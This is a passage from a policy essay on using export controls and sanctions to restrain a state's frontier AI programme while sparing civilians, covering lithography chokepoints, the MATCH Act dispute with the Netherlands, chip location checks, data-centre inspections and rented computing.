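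Dependence may still give leverage, and it can be a good reason to threaten a broad sanction, particularly against a government that doesn't yet care much about its AI programme and for which B is therefore small. But this is a reason for coercion rather than denial, and the sanction would still hit ordinary industry. The countries most dependent on foreign AI supplies tend to be small ones with few chips of their own. Suppliers could refuse a frontier programme's very large orders there without threatening hospitals. A large state with its own chip industry is much harder to deny and has much less to fear from being cut off.

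## Lithography machines and other single-source supplies

Even a state with its own chip industry buys many of its factories' machines from abroad, and a single foreign company makes the most advanced ones. This dependence supports the best reply to the five-step argument. If a coalition could withhold an input that hardly anyone but the target buys, it would not have to restrict the chips that banks and hospitals rent. The input would have to come from a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that only one or a few suppliers can perform.

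### How light prints a chip

A chip factory coats a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate called a mask, and its optics shrink the pattern and project it onto the film. Chemicals wash away the parts of the film that the light has changed, and other machines then etch the bare silicon or lay down metal. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times to build the transistors and the wiring that connects them.

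The light's wavelength limits how fine the pattern can be:

R = k × λ / NA.

R is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the factory's skill, and for a single exposure it can't go below 0.25.

Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and keep a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the numerical aperture (NA) to 1.35. With the process factor k at 0.3, they print lines down to about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, and at the same k they print lines down to about 12 nanometres.

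The finest wiring on a chip of the H100's generation is about 15 nanometres wide. An EUV machine can print it in one exposure. A factory with only DUV machines has to split the pattern into several exposures and align each one with the last to within a few nanometres. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds another chance of a defect.

Advanced AI chips can therefore be made without EUV. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, using only DUV, and the chip's total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,000 is still just over the American limit of 4,800. Chinese factories print Huawei's Ascend AI chips in a similar way. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes this method as more expensive, with fewer working chips from each wafer. Both drawbacks grow with each chip generation because finer patterns need more passes.

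### Why only ASML makes EUV machines

Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. It makes the light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning each into a glowing plasma. Even the best mirrors lose about 30% of the light at each reflection, so only about 2% is left after eleven reflections (0.7¹¹).

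The Dutch company ASML spent roughly two decades developing extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography with money from its largest customers. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up. Start Magazine describes ASML as the only company that can build EUV equipment. ASML depends on one German firm for the mirrors, another for the lasers, and its own plant in California for the light source. A newcomer would have to reproduce all of these and learn to make them work together.

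### The case for withholding the machines

ASML sells around 50 EUV machines a year, at roughly €200 million each. Nearly all go to five chipmakers: TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron. A coalition could ban sales to a state with a simple rule that needs no performance thresholds, checks on cloud customers or lists of scientists.

An EUV machine would be hard to smuggle because it is about the size of a bus and travels in some 40 freight containers. ASML's engineers have to assemble it, and the owner then depends on the company for spare parts, repairs and software. ASML therefore knows where every machine is, while Nvidia can't locate all its chips. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's machines if China invaded Taiwan.

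Withholding EUV machines from a state could deprive it of a chip factory but would do its people very little harm. Households don't buy the machines. They do buy phones and laptops, whose processors are printed on the same machines as AI chips, but the coalition could keep selling those products finished, much as Russia sold Iran finished reactor fuel.

The EUV ban has also worked better than the chip rules. The Dutch government blocked the first sale to China in 2019, under American pressure. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirms that ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. BIS has had to revise its chip rules almost every year to stop leaks, but the EUV ban has not needed similar revisions.

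The comparison with reactor fuel fails for AI chips because, unlike finished phones, they can run a frontier programme. If a coalition withholds the machines but keeps selling AI chips, the programme can just buy them. The coalition therefore has to withhold both, and withholding AI chips affects the businesses that rent them. Withholding the machines makes the chip embargo last, because the state can't make replacements in its own factories. For a small state with no advanced factory, withholding the machines adds little to the chip embargo.

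### Freezing the stock of chips

Combining the two measures would still be gentler than cutting the existing stock of chips, which can ruin ordinary users before it slows the programme. A freeze leaves existing chips in place but stops the stock from growing, so the programme reaches the limit as it expands.

Let the programme start with a share p of the country's AI chips, let its needs multiply by g each year, and let the stock multiply by h each year. The programme needs every chip in the country after

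t = ln(1/p) / ln(g/h) years.

If p is 10%, needs triple each year and the stock is fixed (h = 1), then t = ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. The results below change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Years until the programme needs every chip |
|---|---|
| Starts at 10%, needs triple, stock fixed | 2.1 |
| Needs quadruple, as OpenAI's computing did in 2024 and 2025 | 1.7 |
| Needs double | 3.3 |
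| Needs grow by half | 5.7 |
| Programme starts at 5% | 2.7 |
| Home factories increase the stock by half each year | 3.3 |
| Home factories double the stock each year | 5.7 |
| Government gives the programme at most half the stock | 1.5 |

More efficient training delays the limit, just as slower growth does. If the programme needs three times as much useful work each year but better methods get 1.5 times as much from each chip, its need for chips only doubles each year, and it reaches the limit after 3.3 years instead of 2.1. If methods improve threefold each year, the need for chips doesn't grow and the freeze never limits the programme. The same happens if home factories add chips as fast as the programme needs them (h = g), which is why the machines matter so much to the calculation.

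A modest domestic industry that adds a fixed 20% of the original stock every year extends the limit only from 2.1 years to about 2.5. Its factories would have to keep multiplying their output to give the programme much more time, and that kind of growth is hard without new machines.

The freeze does not harm ordinary users on the first day, but their share of the chips then falls from 90% to 70% after one year and 10% after two, and reaches zero about five weeks later. A government that strictly favours its programme would still ruin its civilian AI services before the programme stopped growing. A cut in existing supply hurts everyone at once, whereas under a freeze ordinary users lose chips only if the government keeps expanding its programme.

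The programme would also keep running after reaching the limit, at ten times its original size and with methods that may still be improving. Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system requires, so nobody knows whether that size is small enough. A coalition that considers it too large would have to act before the freeze took hold, or cut the stock as well.

### Older machines and ordinary chips

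Chinese chipmakers responded to the loss of EUV by buying immersion DUV machines. IO+ estimates that they spent more than $13 billion on these machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are now running in Chinese factories. The Netherlands restricted some, but not all, of the more advanced immersion machines in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, warned in a letter that ASML planned to begin shipping some DUV machines to China in the autumn.

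So the EUV ban did lead to wider controls, because the older machine was a substitute, and that older machine is deeply rooted in civilian industry. Bloomberg Government notes that it prints chips for phones, electric vehicles and AI. Memory makers rely on it, and so do factories that make the better controllers for cars and appliances. (Many of the cheapest appliance chips come from still older equipment.)

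A frontier programme needs only a small part of this machine time. OpenAI used 870,000 H100 equivalents for research and training. About 60 H100 processors fit on a wafer, so making that many would take 14,500 wafers if every chip worked. At 14 EUV exposures per wafer, one machine rated at 160 wafers an hour would finish in 53 days. Defects, repairs and slower running might stretch this to seven months. The factory would also need hundreds of other machines, but very few that use EUV. To deny a country EUV, a coalition therefore has to withhold almost every machine, as it has so far done with China.

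The same computing takes about three times as many chips of the A100's class. If half the chips made are defective, the programme needs some 92,000 wafers. If each wafer goes through an immersion machine 40 times, at 250 wafers an hour, the job would take one machine 1.7 years, or perhaps seven machines one year under realistic conditions. These inputs are rough, but seven machines would be about 2% of the Chinese fleet. The programme's share of DUV machines is even smaller than its likely share of AI chips, and a government could give it priority in the same way. The government could take spare parts from the machines that print car chips, as Russian airlines took parts from some of their aircraft. The coalition would therefore have to disable almost the whole fleet to stop the AI chip lines.

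By contrast, FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports tighter controls, calls DUV lithography the "single most controllable choke point" in China's AI supply chain, because a small group of American and allied companies make the machines and their engineers must constantly service them. It expects that ending this servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. The group is probably right about how controllable DUV is, but the control may not be narrow, since the same engineers service the machines that make ordinary chips.

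### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill along these lines in April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would require the US government to ban sales of certain chipmaking machines to anywhere in China and other "countries of concern", and to make allies do the same. At a minimum, the ban would cover all immersion DUV machines, several kinds of etching and deposition tools, and everything that already needs a licence. Officials would add any other machine or component that these countries can't yet make well and in enough volume to meet 75% of their own demand.

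The ban also covers on-site and remote servicing, which the bill defines to include installation, repair, software updates, training, troubleshooting and sharing good maintenance practices. A factory in China would be exempt only if it already existed when the law took effect and belonged to a company based elsewhere, so an existing Samsung plant there could keep receiving machines.

A separate and considerably wider part of the bill deals with "covered facilities". These include Chinese factories that make advanced chips and any facility belonging to Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong, the largest Chinese memory and contract manufacturers, any Chinese maker of chip equipment, or their affiliates and research partners. Hua Hong mostly makes older kinds of chip, for products such as bank cards and appliances. For these facilities, the ban would apply to products with any American content and to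 foreign products containing chips that American technology probably helped to make, so as worded it would stop a Dutch supplier from selling them a coffee machine with a microcontroller.

Senate Democrats openly describe the countrywide ban as covering tools for both "advanced and legacy chips". It is this broad partly because a factory that makes older chips can learn to make better ones with the same machines. But the bill also aims to preserve the American lead over China in AI and to treat American firms and their foreign competitors equally. Both aims would favour a broad ban even if AI chips could be separated from other chips.

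Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, and officials could extend that once by up to 90 days. If a government refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls directly to that country's machines. It can attempt this because the machines contain American parts and technology. The bill calls a diplomatic agreement the best and most sustainable route, and asks officials to pursue one before the deadline.

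#### What ASML and its customers would lose

Estimates of the cost to ASML differ a good deal. IO+ reported in October that up to $9 billion of sales in China were at risk, compared with the usually cited $1 billion to $1.5 billion of service revenue. In November, IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) put the effect of a full servicing ban at 14–15% of revenue, or about €4.7 billion on 2025 sales of €32.7 billion. That estimate is probably higher than the service revenue because it includes lost sales of new machines, since few customers would buy a machine that nobody may repair. JPMorgan estimated that the MATCH Act would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. China accounted for 33% of ASML's 2025 revenue according to IO+, but 27% according to *New Momentum, Old Problems* from CSIS, a Washington research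 institute. The expected share for 2026 is about 20%.

The losses would also reach people who have nothing to do with either government. CSIS argues that the most immediate risk is to memory chips. CXMT and YMTC, China's two main memory makers, depend heavily on ASML's machines. Memory prices had already risen about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 because AI data centres were buying so much. If the two companies produced less while memory is short, it seems clear that phones and servers would cost more everywhere, though how much more is uncertain.

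#### The Dutch response

The Dutch foreign ministry objected in November that measures reaching beyond American borders were "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc. IO+ reports that the government would rather license sales case by case than impose blanket restrictions. 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports that members of the Dutch parliament also objected, fearing serious damage to ASML and wanting their country to keep control of its own policy, and that some called for protection at European level. On 26 November, The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026) described a new statement from the Dutch government as one of the government's strongest warnings yet.

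In early December the Dutch began appealing directly to Congress. Parliament wrote to American lawmakers that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten, who had called the restrictions "extremely unwise", then announced his own appeal (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 5 December 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should settle export controls through consultation. According to 葉, a senior European official said the White House had answered such complaints by calling the bill an initiative of Congress.

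Like the parliament, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, and China was pushing them to do this anyway. CSIS reports that in December 2025 China told its chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, though it has granted some foreign-owned factories one-year waivers.

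The Dutch government has withheld EUV machines from China since 2019 and restricted some of the older DUV machines in 2023. Neither it nor parliament is asking to sell EUV machines to China, so the allies agree on the narrowest measure, which is withholding EUV. They disagree about restricting the older machines, which affects a large ordinary trade, and about who decides on those restrictions.

#### Where the bill stands

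The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on 22 April 2026, according to TrendForce. In July lawmakers moved to add it to the annual defence bill with two other China measures, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip bills to the defence bill, a move Politico called significant (quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

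Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the leaders needed. Negotiators have softened the servicing rule from an outright ban to a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission to service restricted machines in China. How much this softens the rule in practice depends on how many permissions BIS grants.

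Congress had not passed the defence bill as of 5 December, but leaders want a final vote before the holiday recess. The measure has a good chance because Congress has passed such a bill every year for more than half a century. If the president signs it at the end of December, allies would have until the end of May 2027, or the end of August with the extension.

### Memory and design software

High-bandwidth memory and chip-design software are also often described as chokepoints. High-bandwidth memory is made of memory chips stacked and wired together vertically, then placed beside the AI processor. CSIS explains that this memory holds a model's weights and working data, so its speed largely determines how big a model can be and how quickly it answers. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Chip-design software is almost as concentrated.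 Synopsys, Cadence and a subsidiary of Siemens sell the programs that engineers use to lay out billions of transistors and check them before manufacture.

| Supply | Main makers | Who else in the target country needs it | Suppliers' hold after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Few, if the state can import finished processors | Strong, through parts, repair and software |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, Nikon | Makers of memory, phone and car chips | Considerable, but owners can reuse parts |
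| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Everyone who rents AI chips | None |
| Chip-design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Nearly every company that designs chips | Weak, since copies keep working |

High-bandwidth memory has few uses outside AI chips and supercomputers, so withholding it has little effect on phones and cars. The United States has restricted its export to China since December 2024, after Chinese companies had spent months stockpiling it. But hospitals and banks rent the AI chips that contain this memory, so withholding it is only about as targeted as withholding the chips themselves, though it does help stop a state from making its own AI chips.

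Design software is hard to restrict narrowly, because engineers use much the same programs to design washing-machine controllers and AI processors. In 2022 BIS tried to do so by restricting only the software for a new type of transistor. That rule hardly affects appliance makers, but it also doesn't cover software for designing chips with older transistors, such as the H100. In 2025 Washington imposed a broader cut-off on China as a bargaining move over magnets, but it ended after about six weeks, too soon to show what a lasting one would do.

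### Delay, stockpiles and allies

Withholding lithography machines works slowly. A chip factory takes years to build, ASML's customers often wait a year or more for a machine, and a wafer spends around three months in production. A machine that the coalition refuses to supply today would not have produced chips until well into next year at the earliest. The fastest-built frontier data centre that Finke reports took four months, so a programme that already has chips could finish its most important work before a shortage of machines affected it.

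Stockpiles add to the delay. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would do little to them in that time, which is why the bill's supporters care so much about servicing. IO+ expects the share of working chips to start falling within 12 to 18 months if ASML stops maintaining the machines. Critics reply that Chinese engineers could take the machines apart, modify them and copy them. The engineers have a strong reason to try, and nobody has tested how long 300 machines would last without ASML's support.

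China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. CSIS estimates that China makes only about 1% of the lithography machines it needs, counting all types. An EUV ban probably delays China by several years, and a coalition would need a plan for using that time.

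The ban also depends on a few governments. CSIS says that the Netherlands and Japan can't impose controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on dual-use exports. That seems too strong, since the Dutch restricted DUV machines on their own authority in 2023, but both governments are politically reluctant to act outside it. Tom's Hardware reports that the Netherlands has joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains, while still arguing with Washington about servicing.

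China can put pressure on these governments too. The Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, partly because of the American rule on affiliates of blacklisted firms. China retaliated, and the resulting shortage of simple chips shut down Honda plants in Mexico. According to IO+, China also introduced rules in 2026 that let it severely punish foreign firms for abandoning contracts because of another country's sanctions, so ASML could be unable to obey both Chinese and American law.

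Much of this pressure would disappear if China belonged to the coalition, as Scher and colleagues propose. Most of the states left outside would have no advanced chip factories, so a ban on machines would mainly stop them from building any. The ban would have far less effect on a state that already supplies the others. No country makes an EUV machine alone, and if Taiwan or South Korea left the agreement, the coalition could at least refuse to service the machines there. The United States is the hardest case because it has its own EUV factories, makes the machine's light source and hosts many AI chips. A programme on the scale of OpenAI's research would need only about 7% of those chips at first. If its needs tripled every year, it could grow for nearly two and a half years without new chips.

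## Proposals for keeping AI sanctions narrow

Withholding machines takes years to have an effect. A coalition that wants to act sooner and still spare civilians needs a way to separate a frontier programme from the businesses that use the same chips. Researchers have proposed doing this by limiting how much computing anyone may use, tracking where chips are, inspecting data centres, or letting civilians rent computing instead of owning chips. Most were designing treaties rather than sanctions, so they could assume a government would let inspectors in.

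### Limits on the amount of compute

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have members ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Hobbyists and most university groups could therefore continue as before, and firms could keep running existing models. Officials could also exempt larger runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

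The burden of a limit of 10²⁴ operations falls on firms that want to train their own large models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. A company that wanted to train a model this large for translation or customer service would have to use an existing model instead or apply for an exemption.

A fixed limit on computing also goes out of date as training methods improve. For this reason, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would have experts lower the limits in their proposed "Compute Pause Button" whenever a model matched earlier test scores with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take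 10²² in about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3), and 16 chips could train it in a week. To avoid policing small computers, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, which would spare computer owners but burden AI researchers.

If a state refuses inspectors, a coalition can limit its AI training only by capping chip sales. If 16 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in two years, 32 can do so in one. A cap low enough to prevent training runs of that size would leave a whole country with almost no AI chips. If the coalition worried only about runs above 10²⁶ operations, it could allow 3,200 chips, and for 10²⁷ it could allow 32,000. OpenAI uses roughly 870 chips per million users, so 32,000 chips could serve about 37 million people. Whether a sales cap spares civilians therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the coalition thinks medium-sized models are.

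### Chips that report their location

Recent AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that proves their identity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains how suppliers could use this key to check where a chip is. A server at a known site sends the chip a message, the chip answers using its key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go there and back, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. Timing replies to several servers would narrow down the chip's position.

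A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is where it should be. A slow reply could mean diversion or just a bad connection. If the server's distance estimates are based on ordinary internet speeds, a smuggler could make the chip appear closer by using a faster private line. A smuggler could also take over the server. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry most about someone extracting the chip's key, because another computer could then answer for the chip.

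The system would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have tested a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own version. As a further check, officials could ask owners to send specific, randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within a day or two. If a company had diverted 5% of its chips, requesting 60 chips would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one diverted chip (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

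Location checks on exported AI chips would benefit buyers in third countries most. The United States now requires licences for chip sales to Malaysia and Singapore partly because officials can't tell whether the chips stay there. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of location check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirement "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster says that staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could do it.

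Location reports would do less for civilians in the sanctioned state itself. A chip reassigned from hospital work to a frontier AI programme in the same building would report the same location. The government could also disconnect its chips from the internet, and the coalition would then learn only that they had stopped reporting.

Suppliers could go further and build restrictions into the chips themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests chips that restrict their own operation in places under export controls. Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposals include "offline licensing", in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. A supplier could then disable chips it had already delivered by not renewing their licences, a power similar to the one ASML has over its machines. But if a hospital and the sanctioned programme used the same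 chip, a lapsed licence would stop the work of both.

Such locks are also years away, and chips already sold don't have them. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that engineers need two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand attacks by a capable government that fears being caught. A government that has openly defied the coalition has no such fear and can take chips apart in its own laboratories, so locks for enforcing sanctions would probably take longer.

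### Inspected data centres

Scher and colleagues would require each member to list every cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents within 120 days and bring it into a declared site. Large data centres would mostly stay where they are, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger one and use them remotely. Inspectors would stay on site to check that the chips were running existing models or doing other permitted work. If the inspectors couldn't tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

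Inspection protects more civilian use than the other designs, because banks, hospitals and online shops could keep their AI services. It might also allow more trade. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that American chip controls affect harmless users in more than a dozen countries, and suggests that checking how buyers use chips could replace bans on whole countries. The checks it proposes would cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

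Training a model needs much heavier traffic between chips than serving users does, so one way to separate the two is to restrict the connections. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and the chips training it exchange updates of two bytes per weight, or 200 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a single exchange would take 27 minutes, and 100,000 exchanges would take five years.

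Developers can compress the updates, and much research on training across scattered sites aims to do that. A single group of 128 H100s could also reach 10²⁴ operations in about three months without any outside connection, at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume. Slow links would work well against a run of 10²⁶ operations, which would take one group 25 years, but inspectors would need smaller groups or a closer look at what the chips were doing to enforce a limit of 10²⁴.

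Baker and colleagues describe six ways to get that closer look. Security features in the chip could record its work, devices on the network cables could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors could compare a data centre's electricity use with the work it had declared. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start using these three almost at once, but the results would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were. The technical methods still need a lot of development before they could withstand a determined government.

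Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount allegations that the men showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers, and that one posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors could guard against dummy servers by switching machines on and testing them.

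Governments may find the loss of secrets harder to accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses Vaynman and Volpe's two scales to place frontier computing between missiles in fixed silos and biological weapons. A large cluster is big and uses a lot of power, so outsiders can find it, as they can a silo. But like a biology laboratory, it may do permitted and forbidden work side by side. An inspector who checks one training run might learn how a company organises its research or which sites work for the armed forces. Daley thinks better monitoring could make agreement harder, because the tools that catch cheating also extract more secrets from the data. The inspected government would then withhold data, and its rival would demand more access.

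Daley considers a deal between the United States and China in which both want advance warning of large training runs. A state outside the agreement has less reason to accept inspections, since the inspectors would come from the governments sanctioning it.

### Supervised hosting

A coalition could keep its chips at home and let people in the sanctioned country rent them. Scher and colleagues propose that members generally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members but let them use chips in member countries over the internet, since inspectors would already be monitoring those chips. Similarly, Iran's arrangement with Russia let it buy reactor fuel without needing to own centrifuges.

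At OpenAI's ratio, serving ten million people would take about 8,700 H100 equivalents, a tiny share of the world's supply. The host could let anyone use existing models on machines with slow outside links and reserve large training runs for customers that inspectors had approved, so it wouldn't have to work out which customers were honest. The American rule of November 2026 instead sorts customers mainly by where they or their parent companies have their headquarters. Avellar and Grunewald give a low rating to checks that compare a customer's stated purpose with its line of business, and a medium rating to audits of how much computing cloud companies supply to each customer.

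Delays and privacy rules limit any renting of computing power abroad. A bank would also have to trust a foreign coalition not to cut it off in the next dispute, and its government might forbid it to take the risk. If the offer succeeded, it would free up chips at home for the programme, like the American exemption for recommender systems.

Scher and colleagues mention that members could go further and ban non-members from renting chips or using AI models over the internet, which would remove the civilian alternative altogether. Their draft would also require members to get permission before selling non-members any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, not just AI chips. That includes the main processors in modern phones and laptops. The draft has no presumption against these sales, but if officials handled them as slowly as the Security Council handled Iraq's pumps, the sanction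 would affect nearly everyone who buys electronics.

### Whose consent each design needs

| Design | Civilian use it protects | Whose cooperation it needs | Use against a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | Small training runs and existing models | The state where the chips are | Only as a cap on chip sales |
| Location reports | Chip buyers in third countries | Chipmakers, and owners who keep chips connected | Can show that chips in other countries have stayed there |
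| Expiring licences | Users whose licences the supplier renews | Chipmakers | Could stop locked chips, for every user |
| Inspected data centres | Nearly all services that use existing models | The state where the data centres are | None |
| Supervised hosting | Services that can run from abroad | The host country, and a target that lets its firms rent | Works while the target allows it |

A defiant government can refuse the designs that most precisely distinguish civilian from forbidden work. The remaining measures, which suppliers and hosts can take themselves, cover only chips made or hosted in the coalition. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their hardware limits, chip tracking and legal controls to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to fall if one is missing. Tracking mostly ends once chips cross the border of a state outside the regime.

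### A state that rents part of its computing

Suppose a middle-sized country has no chip factories and 50,000 H100 equivalents. Its frontier programme uses 10,000, and the other 40,000 provide AI services to about 46 million people. The government stays outside the agreement and wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, so it rents another 20,000 chips abroad. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, the programme's 30,000 chips would finish in 39 days. This generously assumes that the two sites can share the work efficiently.

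If the rented chips are in a member country, inspectors should stop that part of the run before it starts, and no civilian loses anything. So the government would do better to rent in a neutral country, perhaps through a reseller. Suppose the coalition finds out about the rental on day 15, when the run is 39% complete.

The coalition's quickest option is to get the foreign data centre to close the programme's account. If the operator can identify that account, only the programme loses its computing. Otherwise, the operator may have to drop the reseller that supplies the programme, along with all the reseller's other customers. A neutral government might also refuse to help. The coalition could then threaten to stop selling chips to that country, but stopping sales would also hurt its banks and cloud companies.

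If the operator closes the account, the programme would have only its own 10,000 chips and would need another 71 days instead of 24. But the government can take 20,000 chips from civilian users, which would halve civilian AI computing. If those chips are in suitable data centres, the programme would still finish on the original date.

An embargo on new chips would come too late to affect this run, and the existing stock would wear out slowly. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre that replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the country would lose about 225 of its 50,000 chips a year. The embargo would matter more for later and larger runs, and it would stop hospitals and firms from expanding their AI services.

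The coalition could make up the civilian loss by hosting 20,000 chips' worth of services abroad, which would take about 0.1% of the world's working AI chips. But the government could then move its remaining 20,000 civilian chips to the programme as well, and the run would finish about ten days sooner. The difference would be greater for a run ten times larger, which would take under eight months on 50,000 chips instead of nearly thirteen on 30,000. The coalition would have to decide whether sparing 46 million people the loss of civilian services was worth letting such a run finish five months sooner.

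Only broader measures would remain. Scher and colleagues list trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council as steps to try before sabotage, seizure of chips or military action. Asset freezes and visa bans on officials would harm few civilians, while trade restrictions could harm almost all of them. None of these steps is likely to change the government's mind within 24 days. Daley points out that a system gives no warning if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

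In this case, measures in place before the run begins spare civilians best. These include inspected data centres in every country that rents out chips and a cap on the number of chips the state can buy. The coalition has few good options once the state owns 50,000 chips.

### A state that makes its own chips

A state with its own chip factories can avoid most of these measures. Its chips wouldn't respond to the coalition's servers or need its licences, and the coalition couldn't cap their number. Location reports could still help keep foreign chips out, but Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. At the speed they assume, even 100,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 12 days.

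Closing foreign cloud accounts would remove only a small part of such a state's computing, though it would hurt exporters and other firms that rented chips abroad. Supervised hosting would be less useful, because civilians would need it only if the government took their chips. The coalition would then have to resort to withholding chipmaking machines, which would hurt ordinary chipmakers, and after that to general trade sanctions against what would probably be a large economy.

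Scher and colleagues mostly avoid this case by putting both the United States and China inside the agreement. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable its AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A government that had decided to build a forbidden system would have strong reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and that sanctions did not stop its weapons programme.

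They also mention stronger arrangements they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, or make chips that need regular approval from several governments to keep working. Members could also place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a member left. A government would need to consent to these only once, when it joined. But the switches would shut down every hospital and bank that relied on the same clusters, and each government would have to trust its main rival never to use them without good cause.
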